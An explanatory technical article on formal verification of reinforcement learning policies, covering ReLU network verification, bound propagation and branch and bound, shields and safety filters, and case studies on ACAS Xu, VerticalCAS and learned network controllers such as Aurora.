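# Formal verification of reinforcement learning policies, alone and with shields or state estimators

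## What it means to verify a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each time step, the agent receives information about the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. It produces a policy, which is a function that maps what the agent observes to an action. In small problems, the policy can be a table with one entry per state. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) puts the number of states in chess at about 10¹²⁰, and the states of a robot or an aircraft are continuous, so in practice the policy is usually a neural network.

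A policy with a high average reward can still choose a disastrous action in some rare state, and testing covers only the states that somebody thought to try. In formal verification, a program called a verifier takes the network and a precisely stated requirement. It tries either to prove that the requirement holds for every input in a given range, usually infinitely many, or to find an input that violates it. Classical software verification can check a sorting routine against the definition of sorting, but nobody can write down the exact function that a trained network should compute. The requirement therefore has to be a fairly narrow property, such as "never accelerate toward an obstacle closer than two metres".

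### The verification query

Most of the work concerns networks built from ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to get z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The last layer usually has no ReLU. If the policy chooses among a few actions, the network outputs a score for each, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. If the policy steers or pushes something, the output is the command itself.

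A verification query consists of the network N, an input condition P and an output condition Q, where Q describes the *unwanted* behaviour. The verifier checks whether some input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an x exists, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no such x exists, so the property holds. A verifier may also run out of time or stop without an answer, which leaves it unknown whether the property holds.

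*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that navigates by lidar, a laser range sensor. Its policy has three outputs: y₀ for driving forward, y₁ for turning left and y₂ for turning right. Suppose an obstacle stands directly ahead. To account for noise, P allows every sensor reading within a small distance of the one the robot would normally get in this situation. Q is the condition that the forward output is at least as high as the other two (y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂). If the verifier returns UNSAT, no reading in that range makes the robot drive forward.

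Verifiers often reduce such a query to a question about one number. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) add layers to the network so that the property holds exactly when the new single output is positive for every allowed input. For a requirement of the form c·y > b, the added layer computes c·y − b, and the verifier checks whether the minimum of this value over the allowed inputs is positive.

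### Why the problem is hard

Without its ReLUs, a network would be a linear function, and linear programming, a fast and standard optimisation method, would answer the query. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and a solver that treats each unit as a plain either/or may have to check all of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) saw this exponential growth in practice with general-purpose solvers, so they built Reluplex specifically for ReLU networks.

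They also stated that the problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and that every other problem with this property can be translated into this one. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. The original argument was to guess an input and run the network on it, but it didn't rule out inputs with too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active. The remaining constraints are then linear, so a linear program can find an input or show that none exists for that guess. To prove that the problem is NP-hard, they encode logical formulas as networks, and they show that it stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

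Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. Having few inputs also helps. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give an upper bound of order n^((ℓ−1)d) on the number of regions, for ℓ layers, n units per hidden layer and d inputs. For fixed ℓ and d this is polynomial in n, and it is far lower for a policy that reads five numbers than for one that reads a camera image. Even so, with three layers, 50 units per hidden layer and five inputs, the bound is about 10¹⁷.

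NP-completeness does not prove that the problem takes exponential time. Froese and colleagues had argued that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method, but they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. An algorithm from OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis and still stand. Fortnow also notes that the new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. The algorithm therefore does not directly give verifiers a fast method.

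Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves under a standard assumption that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even after small random changes to every weight. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on weights lining up in some contrived way that a little random noise would destroy. The theorem is about the worst starting network, so it leaves open how hard typical trained policies are to verify, and some of them are quite manageable.

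A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Soundness matters more for safety work, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous policy, while an incomplete one only leaves some queries open.

### Bounds, lines and splits

Sound verifiers reduce computation by using an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output of the network and perhaps some impossible ones. If that set does not overlap Q, the property holds. If it does, the result is still inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of impossible outputs.

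A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how this works. For x between 0 and 1, let

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. This is true because y is the distance from x to 0.5, which is at most 0.5, but a verifier has to derive this from the weights.

The method that needs the least computation is to pass intervals through the network layer by layer. Here x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the end points is enough, and each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5. Adding the two gives y between 0 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because 1 is more than 0.6. It is loose because the intervals don't capture that both units depend on the same x. One unit reaches 0.5 only at x = 1 and the other only at x = 0, but the upper bound adds the two maximums as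 if they occurred at the same x.

Splitting the input range at x = 0.5 fixes this. On the left half, x − 0.5 is never positive, so the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 0.5. Hence y is at most 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the right half. The two halves cover the whole range, so the property is proved.

A better bound would have made the split unnecessary. Suppose the intervals place a unit's z between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Over that range the ReLU lies between two straight lines:

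αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The linear relaxation of the ReLU bounds it between two lines over an input range [l, u] that crosses zero. The upper line joins the end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with slope α, which *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) allows to take any value from 0 (the horizontal line) to 1 (the identity). A unit whose range does not cross zero is already linear and needs no relaxation. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) sets out a procedure in which the verifier works back from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line, until it has a linear function of the input. The minimum and maximum of a linear function over a box are easy to compute.

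In the example, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so the upper line is z/2 + 1/4. This is x/2 for the first unit and 1/2 − x/2 for the second. The x terms cancel, so the two lines add up to 0.5 and the property follows without any split. Bunel and colleagues use a two-input toy network of the same shape, with output −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) for inputs between −2 and 2, and try to prove that the output stays above −5. Intervals give a lower bound of only −8. The two upper lines add up to 4, so the output is at least −4.

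The slope of the lower line matters when a unit enters the output with a negative weight. Take y = x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) on the same range, whose maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Slope 0 gives y ≤ x and slope 1 gives y ≤ 1 − x, so both bound y by 1. Slope 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5, which is exact. CROWN picks 0 or 1 by a fixed rule and would not find this bound. Its successor, α-CROWN, treats every slope as a variable and searches for the values that give the tightest bound. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the same procedure, which computes interval bounds, then forms a linear bound with adjustable slopes, and then searches over the slopes. The approach also works for curved functions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows that on a stretch where the sine is concave, a chord bounds it from below and a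 tangent from above, which is useful when the proof includes the equations of a physical system.

Even the best linear bounds can be loose. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate units. The result is always 0, but the relaxation replaces the first unit with x/2 + 1/2 and the second with at best x/2, which gives an upper bound of 0.5. Splitting the range at x = 0 makes both units linear on each side, and the bound drops to 0.

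Branch and bound makes such splits systematic. In the version of Bunel and colleagues, the property holds if the output is always positive. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems. It takes one, splits it, and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the output for each part. It discards parts whose lower bound is above zero, since they cannot contain a counterexample, and puts undecided parts back on the list. It also tries concrete inputs, and stops if it finds a counterexample, meaning an input with an output below zero.

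The verifier can split the input range, or it can split on a unit, treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. (In the worked example, the cut at x = 0.5 does both.) Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective for small networks with few inputs but often inadequate for large ones, where splitting on units did better. Splitting on units makes verification complete because once every unit has a fixed phase, the subproblem is a linear program with an exact answer. The number of subproblems can still reach 2ⁿ, so it is important to avoid unnecessary splits. Reluplex, for instance, delays splits as long as possible (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). Most tools that now enter the annual verification competitions combine relaxation and splitting in some form.

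### One decision and a whole run

Everything so far concerns a single evaluation of the network. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and contrast it with multi-step verification, which concerns behavior over time. A multi-step property holds if the system, started from any state in a given set, never enters an unsafe state. Stating such a property requires a model of the plant, the physical or simulated system that the policy acts on. The policy and plant form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the new state determines the next observation.

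The step-wise claim does not imply the multi-step one. For example, a car's brakes might slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and its policy might be proved to brake fully whenever the wall ahead is less than 5 metres away. If the car reaches the 5-metre mark at 10 metres per second, it needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the wall even though every decision satisfies the property. P and Q describe observations and actions, but a crash is a state of the plant, and the proof does not cover how actions lead to states. The policy's earlier actions also determine which observations arrive later, so a run can leave P, and the property does not restrict the policy's actions there. Marzari and colleagues add that a policy can be robust to small disturbances at every step and still fail because the small errors accumulate.

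Checking a single step can sometimes establish safety for the whole run. If a set C of states contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and the closed loop moves from every state in C to a state in C, then the system never leaves C, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The check has to include the plant and hold on all of C, which is usually much larger than a small neighbourhood of one sensor reading. A certificate, such as a barrier or Lyapunov function, expresses this kind of argument as inequalities that a verifier can check. Finding a suitable C or certificate is often the difficult part.

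The alternative is to follow the loop forward and compute the reachable set, which contains every state the loop can enter. A proof over k steps involves k copies of the network and of the plant. Landers and Doryab say policies are harder to verify than image classifiers because of these repeated calls, since a classifier runs only once per picture. The over-approximation at each step also carries into the next, so the bounds tend to widen over the run.

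### Shields, safety filters and state estimators

Agents in real use often combine a network with other components, such as a *shield*, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how to compute a shield from a safety specification and a model of the environment. The algorithm first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then marks any state where, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more such states. The shield permits only actions that are sure to keep the agent among the unmarked states. In the article's example, a drone flies between buildings in a gusty wind, and one cell of the map is dangerous because the wind can push the drone into a building whether it heads north or east.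 The unmarked states form a set like C above, so the guarantee covers the whole run. A shield can either replace a bad action after the policy has chosen it (a post-shield) or give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from (a pre-shield).

Some shields only limit the probability of harm, and a run can exceed that limit even if the shield permits every action in it. In the overview's example, the chance of reaching a bad state within four steps should stay below a limit, and taking a risky action once is acceptable. A shield of the kind the article favours permits an action if the agent *could* still meet the limit by playing safe from then on. This condition holds at every step, so the agent may take the risky action every time and exceed the limit overall.

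A *safety filter*, also called run time assurance, does a similar job for continuous actions such as forces or steering angles. It usually changes the proposed action a as little as possible. If h is a function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and f gives the plant's next state, a typical filter solves

minimise ‖a′ − a‖² over the available actions a′, subject to h(f(x, a′)) ≥ 0,

and passes on the solution. This protects the whole run only if the safe set always offers such an action from inside. Otherwise the filter can reach a state in which its problem has no solution.

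A *state estimator* works on the input side, computing an estimate x̂ of the true state x from past or present sensor readings. Policies and shields often need quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as a speed when only positions are available.

### The full loop

With E for the estimator, S for the shield or filter and f for the plant, one formula describes the whole agent at work:

next state = f(x, S(x̂, policy(x̂))), with x̂ = E(sensor history).

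An unshielded policy with perfect information is the special case in which the shield S passes every action through and the estimator E returns the true state. The model also covers a pre-shield if the policy outputs its scores for all actions and S picks the highest-scoring permitted one. The plant evolves according to the true state x, while the policy and the shield use the estimate x̂.

A plain feedforward network is a fixed chain of sums and ReLUs, and the methods above rely on that structure. S and E can lack it. With a shield, a tiny change in the state can switch the action to a completely different one. A filter outputs the solution of an optimisation problem, which verifiers have no ready-made way to bound. An estimator may have memory, so that the same sensor reading leads to different actions depending on what came before. Marzari and colleagues warn that bounds on such memory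 tend to include internal states that no real history could produce, which leads to false alarms. The proof must also bound the sensor error, the difference between x and x̂.

A good S can, however, make verification much easier. If S returns a safe action no matter what the policy proposes, the safety proof doesn't have to cover the network, and the network's size no longer matters. The proof then depends on the model f, S itself and the accuracy of x̂. Marzari and colleagues regard this as moving the burden of verification rather than removing it, especially where the certificate behind S is itself a trained network. The shielding overview also emphasises the dependence on the model. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it, and no shield can make a vision system recognise an object correctly.

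## Aircraft collision avoidance: the network alone and in flight

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system designed for unmanned aircraft. Once per second, it advises the aircraft to turn or indicates that no turn is necessary. Its designers computed the advice in advance by dynamic programming on a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of an encounter, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state and the penalty for each outcome. Dynamic programming works backward from the outcomes to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every state. The resulting lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified avionics hardware could hold it. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to replace the table, and Katz and colleagues report that these take up less than 3 megabytes.

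The networks are policies, but training them meant fitting an existing table, not running deep reinforcement learning. This makes no difference to a verifier, because it works on the finished weights.

The system takes seven inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the own aircraft's heading, in radians, counted counterclockwise
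- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's heading
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second
- τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, with about 13,000 parameters in total (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

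### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable and a list of linear equations that connect them. When a value is outside its allowed range, simplex moves it back. This may push another variable out of range, which simplex then corrects. To change a variable that an equation currently determines, simplex first *pivots*, which means solving the equation for a different variable. If a variable is out of range and no other variable in its equation can change within its own range to bring it closer, there is no solution.

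A ReLU is not a linear equation, so Katz and colleagues represent each one by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Reluplex lets the two disagree for a while and repairs the disagreement later, just as simplex does with ranges. Their worked example is a small network with input x and two hidden units:

p = x, q = −x, P = ReLU(p), Q = ReLU(q), y = P + Q.

The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output y between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0.

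1. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Now y = P + Q fails. Reluplex raises P to 0.5.
3. P is 0.5 while p is still 0, which violates the ReLU. Reluplex raises p to 0.5.
4. To restore p = x, it raises x to 0.5, and to restore q = −x, it lowers q to −0.5. Q is 0, which is the correct output for −0.5.

Every constraint now holds, so the answer is SAT, with x = 0.5. Reluplex reached it without splitting any unit into active and inactive cases.

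Reluplex splits on a ReLU only when repairs keep failing, which in the implementation means after the fifth repair to that ReLU. It also uses the equations to tighten the range of each variable, which can settle a ReLU's phase without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, this tightening settled all the rest. When a variable's bounds contradict each other, Reluplex also identifies which split caused the contradiction, so it can sometimes undo several splits at once.

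Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries, the slowest in 93 seconds. Under the same four-hour limit, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Two of the four general-purpose logic solvers solved two queries each, and the other two solved none. Reluplex is fast partly because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and recomputed the equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶, but they say this doesn't guarantee soundness. The results below are therefore sound only up to rounding error, although the algorithm is sound in theory.

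### Two properties and their verdicts

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying toward the own aircraft. In that case the network must not advise "clear of conflict":

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies. It took 28,156 seconds in total, or about 11 minutes per network.

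Property 8 applies to the single network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 100. With that much time left, the network should either continue to advise weak left or switch to "clear of conflict":

if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200, then weak left or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

The inequalities are narrower than the description, covering only intruders that are behind and to the right and fly in nearly the same direction. Even so, the property is false. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already pointed to this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

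Properties 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 held wherever Katz and colleagues tested them. Property 1 held on 41 networks and timed out on four, and property 7 timed out on its only network. Property 2, which forbids "clear of conflict" from having the *worst* score when a slow intruder is far away, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the requirement was wrong. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may continue to score turns better than "clear of conflict".

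The completed checks took just over ten days of computing time in total. Computing time depends heavily on the size of the input region. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues checked whether the advisory stays the same for all inputs within a distance δ of a given point. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and about four hours with δ = 0.1.

Current verifiers are far faster than Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for the same ten properties, with the first four now checked on all 45 networks. This makes 186 queries, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved them all, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. The property holds in 139 queries and is violated in 47. Most of the listed run times for these tools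 are a few seconds or less, although one proof took them between 13 and 18 seconds. All three ran on a machine with a graphics processor, so better algorithms account for only part of the speedup.

### What a correct advisory is worth

Property 3 applies only to individual time steps, so it does not rule out a head-on collision. In the situations it covers, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the own aircraft a little over 20 feet to the side. The system should prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft at the same altitude are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. If the aircraft are already at the same altitude, a near collision happens even though the network gives the advice that property 3 requires. Only an earlier advisory could have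 prevented it, and property 3 does not cover earlier advisories.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analyses the closed loop, under assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, between 100 and 1,200 feet per second for the own aircraft and up to 1,200 for the intruder, which flies straight. An encounter begins when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range of the system. A real system would also have to cope with noise, delays and intruders that turn, but it should at least be safe under these simpler conditions.

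Following the reachable set forward from every possible start would be very expensive, so Bak and Tran changed the problem in two ways. They round the state to the centre of a grid cell before each call to a network. The network then receives only finitely many different inputs, and the analysis only has to run it on them, whatever its size or type of layer. They also search backward from the collisions, which fill a much smaller region than the possible starting states:

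1. Take a small set of collision states, together with the advisory that the aircraft was following during the last second.
2. Compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. For a fixed turn rate, the equations of motion are linear and reversible, so this step is exact.
3. Divide that earlier set into grid cells. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the matching network once per cell. Keep only the cells where it outputs the advisory from step 1, since the aircraft cannot have come from the others.
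4. If a remaining cell is beyond 60,760 feet, an encounter can start there and end in a collision. If not, go back another second from the remaining cells.

If every branch runs out of cells before reaching the edge, no collision is possible in the system with rounding. A path that reaches the edge might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the replay doesn't end in a collision, they halve the grid spacing and search again.

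The initial cells measured 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which divided the collision states into 1,267,200 sets. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks produced collisions in the replays too.

In one of the examples, the own aircraft is slow. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the turn comes too late. A longer range might fix this. In a more troubling example, the intruder approaches from behind, and the own aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, when the angle θ wraps around from −π to π. The intruder's position has barely changed, but the network's input has jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider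 this jump a likely cause.

These collisions are rare, which explains how testing could miss them. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With the vertical separation shrinking over time, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million encounters. Random testing also missed collisions at higher speeds. In the same-altitude collisions it found, the own aircraft never flew faster than about 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at about 882.

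The method can also prove safety under narrower conditions. With a finer grid and the own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved in about 32 minutes that no collision occurs. The margin is thin, because the original networks can still cause a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second, and it applies only to the system with rounding, so it would cover a real aircraft only if the installed software included the rounding. Bak and Tran suggest that including it might be attractive for certification, although it makes the advice slightly worse. Such a system would again behave like a large lookup table, but it would fit into a few megabytes.

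This caveat doesn't apply to the counterexamples, because they occur in the original networks. However, they concern an early prototype. Bak and Tran also searched the networks and not the table from which they were compressed, so their result doesn't show whether the counterexamples come from the compression or the table.

### VerticalCAS: the same networks with two different pilots

ACAS Xu turns the aircraft left or right. A related system, VerticalCAS, advises a pilot to climb or descend, and is a test problem in ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools for closed-loop systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that the tools analysed. This version has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. Their inputs are the relative altitude, the own aircraft's vertical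 speed and the time τ until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. Each network's nine outputs range from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute".

The pilot can respond to an advisory with different accelerations. After "do not descend", for example, the pilot may accelerate upward at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. The pilot is therefore part of the plant, and the analysis needs a model of the pilot's choices. Because some tools cannot handle all the choices efficiently, the organisers allow two simplified pilots. One always chooses the middle acceleration, and the other always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

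At the start, the own aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and sinking. The requirement is that the altitude difference exceeds 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps. The tool CROWN-Reach propagates bounds through the network at each step, checks that only one advisory is possible for the whole set of states, and then moves the set forward. It obtained these results:

| Initial vertical speed (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
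|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | violated |
| −25.5 | violated | violated |
| −28.5 | violated | violated |

Each verdict took less than half a second. CORA, another tool, reached the same eight verdicts.

In the second row, the verdict depends on the pilot, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose the networks respond with "do not descend" or "climb", which allow the same three accelerations. Starting from 129 feet, the altitude difference after k seconds with upward acceleration a is

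129 − 22.5k + ak²/2.

With the middle choice, 7g/24 (about 9.4 feet per second squared), the difference falls to 102.8 feet after two seconds and rises back to 103.8 after three. With the weakest choice, g/4 (about 8.05), it is 100.1 feet after two seconds and 97.7 after three, which violates the requirement. The formula also fits the other six verdicts.

Both columns use the same networks, starting states and requirement, but a change of g/24 in the pilot's acceleration leads to a counterexample instead of a proof. A claim that VerticalCAS is verified at −22.5 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the assumed pilot response. Bak and Tran's proof for ACAS Xu likewise assumes that the aircraft turns without delay, so it does not cover a real aircraft that responds later, even with the same network.

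The full requirement covers every sequence of pilot choices, so one violation is enough to show that it is false at −22.5. The proofs at −19.5 do not show that it is true there, because each simplified pilot follows only one rule, while three choices at each of ten steps allow up to 59,049 sequences. Always moving closer to the intruder may not be the worst strategy over the whole run, because a different early choice might lead the networks to give different advice later.

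The definition of "unsafe" matters just as much. Bak and Tran count a collision only when the aircraft are close horizontally and have lost vertical separation. The VerticalCAS requirement covers only altitude, during a period that begins 25 seconds before the aircraft meet horizontally. The counterexample at −22.5 breaks the 100-foot limit about 22 seconds before they meet, so the aircraft may still have time to separate again.

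## Controllers of computer networks: proofs over many steps

Bak and Tran could trace aircraft encounters backward because equations of motion connect each second to the next. A policy that controls a computer network has no such equations, since its next observation depends on other people's traffic. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, still managed to check such policies over several steps, using a tool they call whiRL. They studied three policies:

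- **Aurora** decides how fast a computer sends data. For each of its last ten decisions it observes whether delays are growing, the current delay divided by the smallest delay so far, and the sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets that arrive). A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero keeps it.
- **Pensieve** chooses one of six bitrates for the next four-second chunk of a video. It observes the last bitrate, the seconds of video in the buffer, the speeds and download times of recent chunks, the available chunk sizes and the number of chunks left.
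- **DeepRM** schedules jobs on a computing cluster. It observes how much processor capacity and memory is in use and what each queued job needs, and then either starts a job or waits.

The networks have only 48, 384 and 20 neurons, because their inputs are a few statistics chosen by experts rather than raw data such as pixels. Eliyahu and colleagues ran the verification on modified versions of the networks. They retrained Aurora with ReLUs in place of a curved function, and made Pensieve and DeepRM always take the highest-scoring action instead of drawing one at random.

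### Chaining copies of the policy

*Bounded model checking* searches for a bad run of at most k steps. A state x is here the complete input to the network. The user supplies a condition I for the initial states, a condition B for the bad states, and a transition relation T, where T(x, x′) is true if x′ can follow x. whiRL then places k copies of the network side by side and checks whether there are states x₁, …, xₖ with

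I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)).

This is an ordinary verification query on a network k times as large, so whiRL can pass it to Marabou, an existing verifier. For Aurora, T requires the new history to be the old one shifted by one place, with a new entry at the end. Two successive states therefore share 27 of their 30 inputs, which makes the search much smaller.

The formula covers *safety* properties, which forbid bad states. A *liveness* property requires that a good state eventually occur, for example that Aurora eventually speeds up on an idle link. A finite run shows a violation only if it returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, because that cycle can repeat forever. whiRL searches for such cycles, so it misses infinite violations that never repeat a state. Pensieve's count of remaining chunks rules out cycles, so there whiRL looks for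 a fixed number of steps without a good state.

An UNSAT answer covers only runs of up to k steps. A longer run could still violate the property.

### From k steps to all steps

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended whiRL with *k-induction*, which can cover runs of any length. For a liveness property with good states G, the query drops the initial condition and asks for k successive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good:

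T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

If the answer is UNSAT, every k successive states include a good one, so the system keeps reaching good states forever. For safety, the tool searches for k successive states that end in a bad one. If there are none, a bad state can only occur before step k, and bounded model checking covers those steps. A SAT answer is inconclusive, because the sequence may start in a state that the system never reaches. The tool then increases k and tries again.

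A toy controller shows why k matters. It observes the last two loss rates, the older o and the newer n, and outputs

y = ReLU(o − n) − 0.3.

The controller slows down when y is negative, and y is negative unless loss has just fallen by at least 30 percentage points. The task is to prove that the controller eventually slows down if loss stays between 50% and 100%.

With k = 1, the query is satisfiable because o = 1 and n = 0.6 give y = 0.1. With k = 2, the next state is (n, m), where m is a new reading. Two decisions in a row without slowing down require o − n ≥ 0.3 and n − m ≥ 0.3, so o − m ≥ 0.6. But two readings between 0.5 and 1 differ by at most 0.5, so the query is UNSAT. The controller therefore slows down at least once in every two decisions, however long the loss lasts.

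The proof needs both the transition relation and the assumed range. Without the relation, the two copies would not have to share n, so both could receive (1, 0.6) and the query would be satisfiable. If loss could fall to 30%, the readings 1, 0.7 and 0.4 would produce two decisions without a slowdown, and the proof would succeed only at k = 3.

Amir and colleagues also search for *invariants*, sets that the system never leaves, like C in the introduction. For Aurora, their tool finds simpler properties, which are thresholds for single decisions. For instance, it fixes the inputs to excellent network conditions and uses binary search to bound how sharply Aurora can cut its rate. Another search looks for the sending ratio above which Aurora always slows down. Amir and colleagues ran this search on several Aurora networks with similar rewards and the same training data. In some networks, the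 failures depended on the proportion between the highest and lowest recent sending ratios, and in others on their absolute size, a difference that could not be detected from the rewards.

### Which properties held

Two of the four Aurora properties assume excellent conditions, with delays near the minimum and no packet loss. The other two assume that at least half the packets are lost while delays stay low, which can happen on a link with a very small buffer. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) later rechecked all four properties with their own tool in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*.

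| Requirement for Aurora | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent conditions: do not keep the same rate forever | no violation up to k = 10 | not reported | proved |
| Excellent conditions: eventually speed up | violated (k = 2) | proved for all runs (k = 2) | violated |
| Heavy loss: slow down at once | violated (k = 1) | not reported | violated |
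| Heavy loss: eventually slow down | no violation up to k = 8 | proved for all runs (k = 5) | violated |

In the counterexample to the second requirement, Aurora receives inputs that indicate a perfect connection but keeps lowering its rate to the minimum and stays there. In the counterexample to the third, it keeps its rate unchanged despite high and fluctuating loss.

The results in the second row contradict each other, as do those in the fourth. A cycle without good states can repeat indefinitely, so it yields bad sequences of every length, and k-induction on the same network and encoding could never return UNSAT. Yang and colleagues attribute the fourth row's mistake to an incorrectly encoded property, and report that the whiRL researchers confirmed a mistake in their own papers. Neither of the two k-induction results for Aurora is therefore safe to rely on. A sound verifier doesn't prevent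 this kind of error, because its result is only guaranteed for the property as encoded. Yang and colleagues found that the fourth requirement does hold once the sending ratio is at least about 50, an extreme level of loss.

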